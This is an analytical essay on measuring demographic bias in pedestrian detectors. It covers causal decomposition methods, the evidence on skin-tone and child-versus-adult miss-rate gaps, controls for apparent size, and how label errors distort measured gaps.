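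Interventional effects avoid the problem by giving each child a box size drawn at random from the adults' distribution. The gap then has two parts, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) calls disparity reduction and disparity remaining. In the invented test, which has no other complications, these are 14.0 and 7.8 points. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) estimates figures like these by weighting. Each child with a small box gets a weight of 30/80 = 0.375, and each child with a large box gets 70/20 = 3.5. The weighted children have the adults' mix of box sizes and a miss rate of 22.4%.

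This approach builds on VanderWeele and Robinson's *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (2014), which proposed studying conditions that policy could change instead of changes in a person's race. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, extended the idea to conditions that have causes of their own. They reanalysed American survey data on men aged 14 to 22 in 1979. In 2006, the Black men earned about a third less per hour than the white men, a gap of −0.41 in log wages. Jackson and VanderWeele calculated how far the gap would close if the groups had equal childhood circumstances, equal scores on a test of school skills, or both.

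| What they equalised | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

Ordinary mediation analysis equalises test scores among men with the same childhood circumstances. It starts from a smaller gap, because comparing men from similar homes has already removed the part due to unequal homes. Jackson and VanderWeele object that this could match poor Black children with poor white children whose scores are also low. Their own method, in the last row, adjusts for childhood circumstances when estimating how test scores affect wages, but leaves the difference in circumstances between the groups as it is. The remaining gap is the −0.11 left after equalising both circumstances and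 scores, plus the part of the effect of childhood circumstances that does not act through test scores.

The −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, twice that of the other remaining gaps, so the 66% is much less certain than it looks. The choice of target also matters, because equalising years of education instead of test scores with the same method closed only 27% of the wage gap.

For pedestrian detection, this method suits a comparison of two districts with different street lighting, even though lighting doesn't mediate the effects of age or sex. Suppose the darker district also has more traffic, which hides people. Ordinary mediation analysis would compare residents on streets with equal traffic and so leave out part of the gap. Jackson and VanderWeele's version would adjust for traffic when estimating the effect of light, but would keep the difference in traffic between the districts, as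 a city would if it changed only the lighting.

*Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) criticises the random draw because it changes who has a factor as well as making the factor equally common in both groups. If the darker district had put its few lamps at its most dangerous crossings, random assignment would move them elsewhere. Part of the calculated change would then come from losing that placement rather than from the change in the number of lamps.

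### Mediation analysis of AI systems

To separate size, occlusion and other mediators, an evaluator has to divide the indirect effect among them. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) does this by putting the mediators in causal order and switching them one at a time from one group's values to the other's. In one of its analyses, the effect through occupation was about twice the effect through weekly working hours, though neither was large. If annotators draw boxes around only the visible part of a child behind a parked car, occlusion would come before box size in the order, and the evaluator would credit each with the change that switching it adds. Body height affects both occlusion and box size, so this division also needs assumptions that the evaluator can't confirm from the images alone.

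*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) applies the approach to language models. It splits a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, where the spurious part comes from confounders. It does this for both real-world data and a model's output, and measures how each part changes when the model's assumptions replace the real relationships. A language model can be wrong about who has which background, how group affects the mediators, and how all of these affect the outcome, and the framework treats these errors separately. Plečko uses it to study models' assumptions about race and substance abuse, race and chronic disease, and sex and income. A pedestrian detector is a simpler case because the people, their surroundings and their sizes come from the real world, and the model performs only the final step, detection.

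Rajamanickam's mortgage study is the most detailed numerical example from 2026. Using 89,465 applications from New York State in 2022, Rajamanickam estimated a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the denial rates for Black and white applicants. About 6.1 points ran through debt, credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio, and 1.9 points were direct. The outcomes are lenders' decisions, not an AI system's errors. Rajamanickam says the method works even when unmeasured causes affect both an applicant's finances and the decision. But the proof assumes that the denial rate among people with given finances is the rate that would result from giving them those finances, which is true only if no such causes exist.

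The credit scores are also a problem because they were not in the data. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for refusal for rejected ones. The scores, which serve as the mediator, therefore contain information about the outcome they are supposed to explain. The direct effect has an E-value of 1.68, so a fairly modest hidden factor could account for it. Its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, and the E-value at the lower end is only about 1.1.

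In AI research, "causal mediation analysis" can also refer to a method in which the mediators are a model's internal activations, not features of the people in the images. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used this method on models that process images and text, replacing their activations, and found that gender bias in the output was most sensitive to the layers that process language. This can help developers locate a bias inside a model, but it does not measure how much of a gap between groups comes from size or lighting.

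None of these studies covers pedestrian detection, and there seems to be no published mediation analysis of a pedestrian detector. The method would fit, because *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) explains how to divide a gap in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and a miss rate is an error rate. The closest work is by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who repeated their comparisons of poses using only people more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept its direction, and the average gaps changed by 0.11 to 1.42 points. They concluded that size has a negligible effect on these gaps. Their restriction resembles a controlled direct effect for large figures, so it shows that the gaps between poses do not depend on tiny figures, but not how much of a gap between children and adults runs through size. In face recognition, *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025)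 narrowed a gap between white and Black women by about 30 to 58% by matching the brightness of their faces, also without a formal mediation analysis.

### Should the mediated part be subtracted?

Separating the part of the gap that runs through size helps a developer choose what to fix. A team that sees only the 21.8-point gap might spend its money on photographs of children, when about half of the gap would remain even if the detector treated children and adults of the same size identically. A team that attributes the whole gap to size may never notice that the detector does worse on children even when they fill as many pixels as adults.

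It is dangerous for a safety report to give the direct effect of age in place of the total gap. Suppose the developer removes the direct effect and the interaction, so that the detector misses 30% of small figures and 8% of large ones whatever their age. The manufacturer could truthfully report a direct gap of zero, but the detector would still miss 25.6% of the children and 14.6% of the adults. A child in front of the car is no safer when the gap is due to size.

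Which paths count as acceptable is a value judgement that statistics cannot settle. The method in Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko's *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lets the user choose which causal effects to remove from a language model's output. Credit law offers one way to draw the line. Rajamanickam relates the direct part to disparate treatment and the indirect part to disparate impact. American law gives lenders no business-necessity defence for disparate treatment, but a lender can sometimes defend disparate impact if the financial feature predicts repayment. A similar defence makes little sense for pedestrians, because a child's height does not justify a higher risk of being hit.

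Developers can also reduce a mediated gap. In the invented test, halving the miss rate for small figures, to 15% for adults and 21% for children, would cut the gap from 21.8 points to 9.5. Removing every difference between children and adults of the same size would cut it only to 11.0. The first improvement ignores age but would do more for children, and the developer would get little credit for it in an evaluation that subtracted the effect of size.

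## Are darker-skinned pedestrians detected less often under equal conditions?

Published tests on street photographs give little sign that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones when a detection needs only the usual 50% overlap with the labelled box. Some older detectors drew boxes that fit darker-skinned people less closely. Nearly all the evidence comes from two studies, from 2019 and 2023, and newer models now outperform the detectors they tested. Both studies took their skin-tone results from the same collection of American street images, and neither controlled for several scene conditions at once.

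### Looser boxes in the 2019 test

Wilson and colleagues used BDD100K, a collection of images from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in sunlight, grouping types 1 to 3 as lighter-skinned and types 4 to 6 as darker-skinned. They kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, so the test covers only people near the car. An adult in a box of the minimum size might be 140 pixels tall, which puts them about 12 metres away in the camera model used earlier.

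The eight detectors were Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN models, each design built with four different backbones, the part of the network that extracts visual features. Their developers had trained all eight on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. Wilson and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN themselves on BDD100K ten times and averaged the results. They scored the detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

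| Detectors and test images | AP50, lighter | AP50, darker | AP75, lighter | AP75, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight COCO-trained detectors, everyone | 92.0 | 91.4 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| The same eight, without occluded people | 94.9 | 94.8 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| BDD100K-trained detector, everyone | 90.2 | 89.9 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| BDD100K-trained detector, by day | 91.8 | 91.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| BDD100K-trained detector, at night | 81.4 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 53.2 |

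At 50% overlap, performance on the two groups was almost equal, and two of the eight COCO-trained detectors did slightly better on darker-skinned people. At 75% overlap, which requires a tighter box, all eight did worse on darker-skinned people, by 6 to 16 points.

Some of the AP75 gap could come from differences in how datasets draw boxes around people. BDD100K's boxes often include an umbrella or suitcase that someone is carrying, and COCO's generally do not. A COCO-trained detector may therefore draw a box around a person with luggage that is too small, which can put it below the required 75% overlap. If one group carried more in these photographs, its AP75 would be lower. The detector trained on BDD100K, which had learned the same convention as the test labels, had an AP75 gap of 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 for a COCO-trained detector of the same design. Retraining changes much more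 than the box convention, though, so the convention may not account for the whole difference.

### One condition at a time

Wilson and colleagues checked two explanations for the gap. The first was occlusion, since people walking in groups hide one another. When they removed occluded people, scores rose for both lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians, but the AP75 gap grew from 11.2 points to 12.5, so the gap can't be due only to darker-skinned people being hidden more often.

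The second possible confound was time of day, which they tested only on the detector they had trained themselves. By day, its AP75 was 5.5 points lower for darker-skinned people, close to its overall gap of 6.3 points. At night, its AP75 was 11.5 points higher for darker-skinned people, but the night images contained only 15 of them. About 19% of the lighter-skinned people and 17% of the darker-skinned people appeared in night images, so a different mix of day and night could hardly have created the gap.

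Wilson and colleagues suggest in their abstract, based on these checks, that the gap does not merely reflect darker-skinned people appearing in harder scenes. The checks support the narrower claim that neither occlusion nor time of day explains the gap by itself. Wilson and colleagues never compared unoccluded people in daylight, ran the two checks on different detectors, and did not control for distance, clothing or background. Clothing could matter a good deal, because it covers most of a pedestrian's visible body. The sample was too small for a joint comparison anyway, with only 75 darker-skinned people in daytime images.

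Even the raw gap is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues used a general bound that puts a score measured on n people within √(ln(1/0.05)/n) of its true value with 95% probability. That is about 17 points for 100 people and 9 points for 387, so an 11-point gap is smaller than the combined margin. They used the same formula to estimate that detecting a 5-point gap would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, since the margins at those sizes are 1.6 and 2.7 points. The bound is cautious, and resampling the test people would probably give a narrower range. The agreement among the eight detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people.

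Wilson and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by retraining their detector with errors on darker-skinned people counted two, three, five or ten times. BDD100K's training images contain about 3.5 times as many labelled lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones, so errors on lighter-skinned people normally have more total influence on training. At a weight of three, AP75 rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, which narrowed the gap only from 6.3 points to 5.1. AP75 for darker-skinned people also varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs, so the gains may partly reflect that variation. If the gains are real, the original detector could have done better on both groups, but the imbalance in training weight explains little of the gap between them.

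### A headline figure that changed

The 2023 study has a larger sample and two versions that disagree. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the revised version, and its age and gender averages are the ones given earlier from *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The researchers added their own age and gender labels to four sets of street images. For skin tone, they used existing BDD100K labels covering 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, the same counts that Wilson and colleagues obtained for the BDD100K training images. The skin-tone results therefore rest on one of the four datasets, and again on people close to the camera.

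In the first version, detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people on average. The gap came largely from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 306 of the 789 darker-skinned people (38.78%). In the revised version, YOLOX missed 30 (3.80%) and RetinaNet missed 35 (4.44%), and on average the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often.

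Both versions also give miss rates in dry weather, which show how narrow the change was:

| Detector | First version, lighter | First version, darker | Revised, lighter | Revised, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
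| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |

Results for six of the detectors barely changed. In the first version, the average gap in dry weather was 7.36 points, of which YOLOX and RetinaNet contributed 6.4.

Li and colleagues present the revised skin-tone results without mentioning the earlier figure or explaining the change. They used larger backbones in the revision, which could have improved the detectors. But a better backbone should help both groups, and YOLOX's miss rate fell by about a third for lighter-skinned people and by nine-tenths for darker-skinned people. A mistake in processing the first results, such as losing detections for some images, would fit this pattern better, though this is a guess. It would also make it less surprising that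 two networks of different design each missed 306 people, although they did not miss exactly the same people, since their dry-weather rates differ slightly.

In the first version, Li and colleagues made two further claims that depended on these detectors. They concluded that one-stage detectors, which propose and classify boxes in a single pass, were especially prone to missing darker-skinned people, and that low light widened the gap. In the revised results, both one-stage detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, miss darker-skinned people less often than lighter-skinned ones, and the average gap at night favours darker-skinned people.

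News coverage in 2023 reported the first figure, and the claim persists even though that figure no longer holds. In 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues still listed a higher miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians among the biases that earlier studies had revealed.

### Opposite gaps inside the revised average

The revised average of 0.44 points is close to zero because two kinds of detector disagree. Four of the eight, YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, are general detectors that find many kinds of object. ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet are specialised for pedestrians. Averaging the published miss rates within each type gives the following:

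| | Lighter-skinned missed | Darker-skinned missed | Gap, darker minus lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General detectors, all images | 6.2% | 3.6% | −2.5 |
| General detectors, day | 5.6% | 3.6% | −2.0 |
| General detectors, night | 9.2% | 3.8% | −5.4 |
| Pedestrian detectors, all images | 54.1% | 55.8% | +1.6 |
| Pedestrian detectors, day | 48.6% | 50.7% | +2.1 |
| Pedestrian detectors, night | 85.2% | 84.2% | −0.9 |

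All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, and the difference was statistically significant for all but YOLOX. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, but none of those gaps was significant. The largest was CSP's, at 3.4 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.4 to 7.2). With this sample, a gap has to reach about 2 points to be significant for a detector that misses one person in twenty, and about 4 points for one that misses half.

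The general detectors are the better guide to a working system. The pedestrian detectors missed more than half of these people, although everyone in the comparison was large in the image. A gap in detectors that miss so many people near the car is weak evidence about a detector that a manufacturer would use. The same four missed about a third of the men across all four datasets, so they performed unusually badly on BDD100K, perhaps because their developers trained them on European streets.

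The miss rates imply that the night images contained 411 lighter-skinned and 119 darker-skinned people, 15% of each group, so standardising for time of day would leave the raw gap unchanged. At night, the general detectors each missed between three and six of the 119 darker-skinned people. The reversed gap that Wilson and colleagues found at night, based on 15 people, therefore reappears in a larger set of different people from the same collection. Among the individual detectors, though, only RetinaNet has a night-time gap too large to attribute to chance.

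A higher detection rate for darker-skinned pedestrians at night would not show that darker skin makes people easier to detect, because the comparison includes only people whose skin tone annotators could tell. On a dark street, annotators can probably identify darker skin only when the person is well lit or very close, so the darker-skinned people in the comparison may be unusually easy to detect. This is selection on a collider, and adjusting for time of day does not remove it.

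Li and colleagues also examined contrast, and the results again differed by detector. In the lowest-contrast images, CSP and PRNet missed darker-skinned people more often, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN missed lighter-skinned people more often. The study measured contrast across the whole image rather than between each person and their background, so a bright street with one pedestrian in deep shade still counts as high contrast. The rain results appear to include only 37 darker-skinned people, which is too few to support a conclusion.

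The 2019 and 2023 results do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues (2023) counted a pedestrian as detected at 50% overlap, and Wilson and colleagues (2019) also found almost no difference at that threshold. The 2019 gap appeared at 75% overlap, which Li and colleagues did not test on their larger sample. The looser boxes around darker-skinned pedestrians in the 2019 study remain unexplained.

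### Tests since 2025

No published study seems to compare the newest detectors by skin tone on street images. The nearest is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which tested the detector YOLO11-l for bias before using it to find people in a huge set of web images. The test used the FACET photographs, which have skin-tone labels on a ten-step scale but are not limited to streets. Average recall ranged from about 82% to 83% across groups, and the detector did slightly better on darker skin tones. Gustafson and colleagues had found the opposite in the same photographs with an earlier detector.

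In the 2025 test, YOLO11-l's recall was about 3 points lower for people with gender labels than for people with skin-tone labels. The gender-labeled group includes many of the roughly 10% of people in FACET who have no skin-tone label. If that 10% accounts for the whole difference, recall for them was about 30 points lower than for everyone else. Any comparison by skin tone leaves these people out, and nobody knows how they divide between the groups.

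Missing skin-tone labels are a bigger problem in street scenes. In *InsightBoard*, Chen and Grant (2026) describe a tool for monitoring subgroup scores during training, which they tried on a YOLOX detector with BDD100K. Their data labeled 2,883 people as lighter-skinned, 847 as darker-skinned and 6,614 as unknown. They give no scores by skin tone. Their main result compares men by day, at 94.8%, with women at night, at 59.3%. Because the two groups differ in both gender and lighting, the 35-point gap can't show how much either one contributes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' much larger test in 2025 did not compare skin tones.

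Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at King's College London studied race and self-driving cars, but they tested yielding decisions rather than detection. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, they asked AI language models whether a car should stop for a pedestrian. The text models received scene descriptions that were identical except for the pedestrian's stated characteristics, while the models given images had to infer the pedestrian's group themselves. The models' yes-or-no answers don't measure whether a detector finds a person or whether a car brakes.

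## Are children missed because they appear smaller?

In tests on photographs, pedestrian detectors have missed children more often than adults, and this gap is much wider than any reported between skin tones. Detectors do badly on small bounding boxes, and children have smaller boxes because their bodies are smaller, so size probably accounts for part of the gap. Nobody knows how large that part is, because no published test seems to compare children and adults with boxes of the same height in real street images.

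### The gap before any control for size

The earliest of these tests used the INRIA Person Dataset, which contains photographs of people in urban places. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in its test images as children or adults and rescored the public results of 33 detection methods. Twenty-seven of them missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best performers. The average gap was about 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 points across the best 24.

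The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same few children. Only 7% of the 589 labelled boxes, about 41, were children, so each missed child raises the miss rate by about 2.4 percentage points. A gap of 4 to 7 points therefore amounts to two or three children. Most of the methods were also older classifiers using hand-designed image features, and only two were deep neural networks.

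Li and colleagues had far more data, with 591 children and 19,524 adults. In all 32 combinations of their eight deep-learning detectors and four image sets, the miss rate was higher for children, and in 30 of them the difference was statistically significant. The average rates of 43.89% and 23.75% conceal a large difference between the two kinds of detector:

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
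|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 9.3% | 34.9% | 25.5 | 3.7 |
| Four pedestrian detectors | 38.2% | 52.9% | 14.8 | 1.4 |

The two most accurate detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed children about five times as often as adults. Better detectors found more children and more adults, but they improved proportionally much more on adults.

Time of day makes the gap look smaller, so it cannot explain it. The average gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, but 20.1 overall. The miss rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children were in night images, where everyone is harder to find. If both groups had the same mix of day and night images, the gap would be about 23 points.

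### Small boxes, and a check that cannot test them

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children appear smaller. They plotted the boxes of children and of missed pedestrians and found that both tended to be small, with none taller than 400 pixels or wider than 200. The plots would show this pattern if size explained the whole gap, but also if a detector did worse on small figures in general and missed children twice as often as adults at every height. Size may therefore contribute to the gap, but only a comparison of children and adults at the same height in pixels could show how much.

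Li and colleagues and Brandão both limited their tests to fairly large and visible people, and Brandão did so partly to separate age from box size. A minimum height of 50 pixels removes the smallest figures, but the remaining children are still smaller than the remaining adults.

Li and colleagues also ran a robustness check, but it did not control for apparent size. Because adults outnumbered children 33 to 1, they repeated the comparison with all of the children and random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults. The gap remained significant each time, and its average rose from 20.1 points with all of the adults to 21.2 with 20% of them.

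This result was close to guaranteed. The children's miss rate could not change, because the detectors were tested on the same children each time. The adults' rate could change only by chance, because a random fifth of the adults has about the same mix of sizes, distances and obstacles as the whole group. The check shows that the gap does not depend on the number of adults, but it does not test whether size explains the gap. To test that, the evaluator would have to drop mostly adults with tall boxes until the adults' box heights matched the children's. Weighting the adults to match would do the same without discarding anyone.

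If size were the whole explanation, detectors would miss adults with child-sized boxes as often as they miss children. Faster R-CNN's published miss rates are 26.1% for children and 5.2% for adults, so it would have to miss those adults five times as often as adults in general. The pedestrian detector CSP would have to miss them only 1.3 times as often, which is easy to believe. A fivefold increase is possible, since heavy occlusion can raise a miss rate even more, but it seems a large effect for size alone among people who are at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden.

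### Giving the detector more pixels

In *Age Should Not Matter*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022) changed the number of pixels directly. They relabelled the INRIA photographs and tested SSD, a detector that resizes every photograph to a fixed size before processing it. They tried three image sizes, with three batch sizes (the number of images the network processes between updates) for each, and trained on equal numbers of children's and adults' boxes. The ranges below cover the three batch sizes.

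| Input size in pixels | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 150 | 14.1–15.2% | 17.3–21.2% | 2.4–7.1 |
| 300 × 300 | 14.1–14.7% | 15.4–17.3% | 1.3–2.7 |
| 600 × 600 | 13.4–14.4% | 15.4% | 1.0–2.0 |

The same people appear at every input size, in the same place and pose, so nothing about the scenes can explain why the gap narrows. The direction of the result supports Kogure and colleagues' conclusion that box size is a major factor in the gap.

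The test set seems to include too few children to show how much apparent size matters. The children's miss rates in the paper move in steps of 1.9 points, which fits a test set of only 52 children. If so, SSD missed between 9 and 11 children at the smallest input size and 8 at the largest, a difference of at most three children. The remaining gap of 1 to 2 points is about one child, while the margin of error for a sample of 52 is roughly 10 points either way. Children also still had fewer pixels than adults at each input size, so the experiment did not compare the two groups at equal size.

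The same team also tested whether detectors do badly on children because the training data contains few of them. They added mirror images of the children to the training data. At the largest batch size, the miss rate fell from 17.3% to 15.4% for children and from 13.1% to 10.7% for adults. At the other two batch sizes, only the adults' rate improved. They concluded that the shortage of children in the data is not directly relevant. That goes too far, because mirroring adds no new children, and the change in the children's rate at the largest batch size again amounts to one person.

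### Equal size in a simulator, measured distance on the street

Pathiraja and colleagues came closest to an equal-size comparison, using the simulator CARLA. DETR, the detector they tested, did worse on small body types, by up to 9.5 points in average recall in clear weather. When they split the pedestrians into "closer", "midway" and "farther" bands, the disadvantage disappeared in the "closer" band.

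This suggests that children are at a disadvantage mostly at a distance, but the comparison has limitations. The bands were based on the area of each box, so a child could share a band with an adult standing farther away. The score was the detector's average confidence in the people it found. Children it missed entirely did not lower that average, so the detector could be equally confident in children and adults but still miss them at different rates.

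Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, used nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore that includes each pedestrian's measured distance, body height and visibility, and whether the person is a child. They trained a model to predict from these and other factors whether a detector would find a pedestrian, and ranked the factors by their influence on the prediction. For the three detectors that used cameras, distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most, and apparent height mattered more than apparent width. The three that used a laser scanner were less sensitive to distance, so a gap caused by apparent size might be smaller for them.

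This kind of ranking can't replace an adjusted gap, because it averages each factor's influence over all pedestrians. A category as rare as "child" would rank low even if it made a great difference for children. But an evaluator could use the same records to compare children and adults at the same measured distance, which is the better control for the same-scene question.

### Size control on 195,000 pedestrians

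The most thorough published size control comes from a study of pose rather than age. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used 194,909 pedestrians with annotations marking 17 body points, including the knees, elbows and eyes, and whether each point was hidden. A program used these points to determine whether the legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The researchers also sorted people into front, side and back views, using the annotated angle at which each person faced the camera. They compared the miss rates of eight detectors across these groups, then repeated every analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total.

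The table gives the average gaps when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25 count. For three comparisons, the paper's description of the change is ambiguous about whether the gaps keep their minus signs, so the table gives both possible values.

| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap, everyone | Cohen's h | Gap, over 110 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 | 0.16 | 6.7 |
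| Elbows straight | Elbow bent | 4.9 | 0.12 | 4.3 or 5.5 |
| Side view | Front view | 3.0 | 0.07 | 4.2 |
| Side view | Back view | 6.3 | 0.15 | 4.9 or 7.7 |
| Front view | Back view | 3.3 | 0.09 | 3.1 or 3.5 |

Every gap remained after figures below a minimum height were excluded. The leg gap hardly changed, so small figures clearly do not cause it. The paper calls the effect of size negligible throughout, but for body orientation the gap between side and front views grew by 40%. The control is also coarse because it does not equalise heights above the minimum. That is good enough for pose, since people with bent and straight elbows are about equally tall. Children and adults differ in height, so an evaluator comparing them would need narrow height bands.

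Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is a measure of how large a difference between two proportions is:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The angles are in radians, and the two proportions here are miss rates. The same percentage-point gap gives a larger h near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so a five-point gap between 5% and 10% gives an h of 0.19, while one between 45% and 50% gives 0.10. YOLOv12-X's leg gap more than tripled as the confidence threshold rose from 0 to 0.75, but h rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 because the overall miss rate climbed from 5.5% to 51.3%. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe pose gaps from 0.2 upwards as medium to high.

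They report h because p-values are not very informative in so large a sample. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the detector really missed both groups equally often. It depends on the sample size as well as the gap. With 194,909 pedestrians, a difference of 0.4 points between the two leg groups would be significant at the usual 5% level. With no confidence threshold, YOLOv12-X missed people facing the camera 0.3 points more often than people seen from the side. This gap is also significant, but h is 0.01 and the difference would hardly matter in practice.

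Small samples can instead hide a real gap. Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, and suggest that rain may reduce bias. The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 children. With so few, the gap for a detector that misses half of all pedestrians must be about 22 points to be significant. The average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather, so the children's disadvantage had not changed, but there were too few children for it to reach significance.

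By the same measure, the age gap is large. The average miss rates for children and adults give an h of 0.43, nearly three times the largest average for pose. The h is 0.61 for Faster R-CNN and 0.26 for CSP. A large effect size doesn't rule out confounding, though, and the age gap could still come mostly from differences in box height.

### Do children move differently?

Brandão suggested that children might also be harder to find because they run, play and bend down more than adults do. The pose results give little support to the explanation about running. The detectors found people with legs apart or knees bent more easily than people standing with their legs together, so a running child should be easier to find. The data have no category for crouching or bending over, and nearly all of the evidence presumably comes from adults.

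Occlusion is a more promising explanation. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Joints tend to be hidden together, so these are not separate effects, but the pattern is what one would expect for people behind parked cars and other low obstacles. A car that hides an adult's legs may hide a small child up to the neck. Occlusion can't explain much of the gap that Li and colleagues found, because they included only people with little or no occlusion, but it would add to children's risk on real streets.

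### What an equal-height test would need

The comparison would not require new photographs, because Li and colleagues have published their age labels and the boxes give each person's height in the image. An evaluator could sort everyone into narrow bands of box height and standardise both groups' miss rates to the children's mix of heights. If the gap stayed near 20 points, size would explain little of it, and if it fell close to zero, size would explain most of it, at least within these images.

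*Occlusion for Free* shows how to check that the bands are narrow enough. In its street images, largely hidden people stood 16.9 metres away on average and visible ones 13.2 metres. A randomly chosen hidden person was farther away than a randomly chosen visible one 62% of the time. When people were split into three distance bands, the figure within each band was between 46% and 59%, close to the 50% expected if distance did not differ. For age, the evaluator would check that, within each band, a randomly chosen child's box is shorter than a randomly chosen adult's about half the time.

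The main obstacle is the small number of children. Five height bands with about 118 children each would leave a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way on the children's miss rate in each band, and about 4 points on the overall rate. That is enough to tell whether most of a 20-point gap remains at equal height, but not to detect a remaining gap of two or three points. Narrowing the overall margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 children, four times as many as Li and colleagues found in 8,311 images.

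## Can the labels and the choice of images produce a gap?

Comparing children and adults at equal box height, or two skin-tone groups in equal light, works only if the labels are sound. Annotators assign each person to a group and draw the box around them, and anyone they leave unlabelled drops out of the comparison. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a gap between groups that the detector finds equally well, or hide a real one.

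### Group labels that are wrong at random

Suppose a detector misses 30% of darker-skinned people and 20% of lighter-skinned people. Of the people whom annotators label as darker-skinned, 80% really are, and of those they label as lighter-skinned, 95% really are. The first labelled group then has a miss rate of 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 20% = 28.0%, and the second has 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 20.5%. The evaluator sees a gap of 7.5 points instead of 10. In general:

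observed gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

Here p and q are the shares of correct labels in each labelled group, so the factor in the example is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the rule for a family of fairness measures that includes differences in miss rates. If p and q add up to 1, the labels carry no information about group and the observed gap disappears. An evaluator who knows p and q can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by the factor, but has to divide the margin of error too, so 7.5 ± 3 points becomes 10 ± 4.

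Annotators can be very accurate and still produce a low p when one group is rare. About 3% of the people in Li and colleagues' images are children. If annotators recognised 95% of children and 95% of adults, then among 1,000 people they would correctly label about 28 of the 30 children but also label about 48 of the 970 adults as children. Only 37% of the people labelled as children would be children, and the measured age gap would be little more than a third of its true size.

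Li and colleagues did much better than that, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847 between their two annotators for age in the EuroCity-Night images. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). This value implies that the annotators disagreed about roughly 20 of the 4,233 people, 68 of whom ended up labelled as children. Random mistakes on this scale would have made the age gap look somewhat smaller, so they can't explain why it is large.

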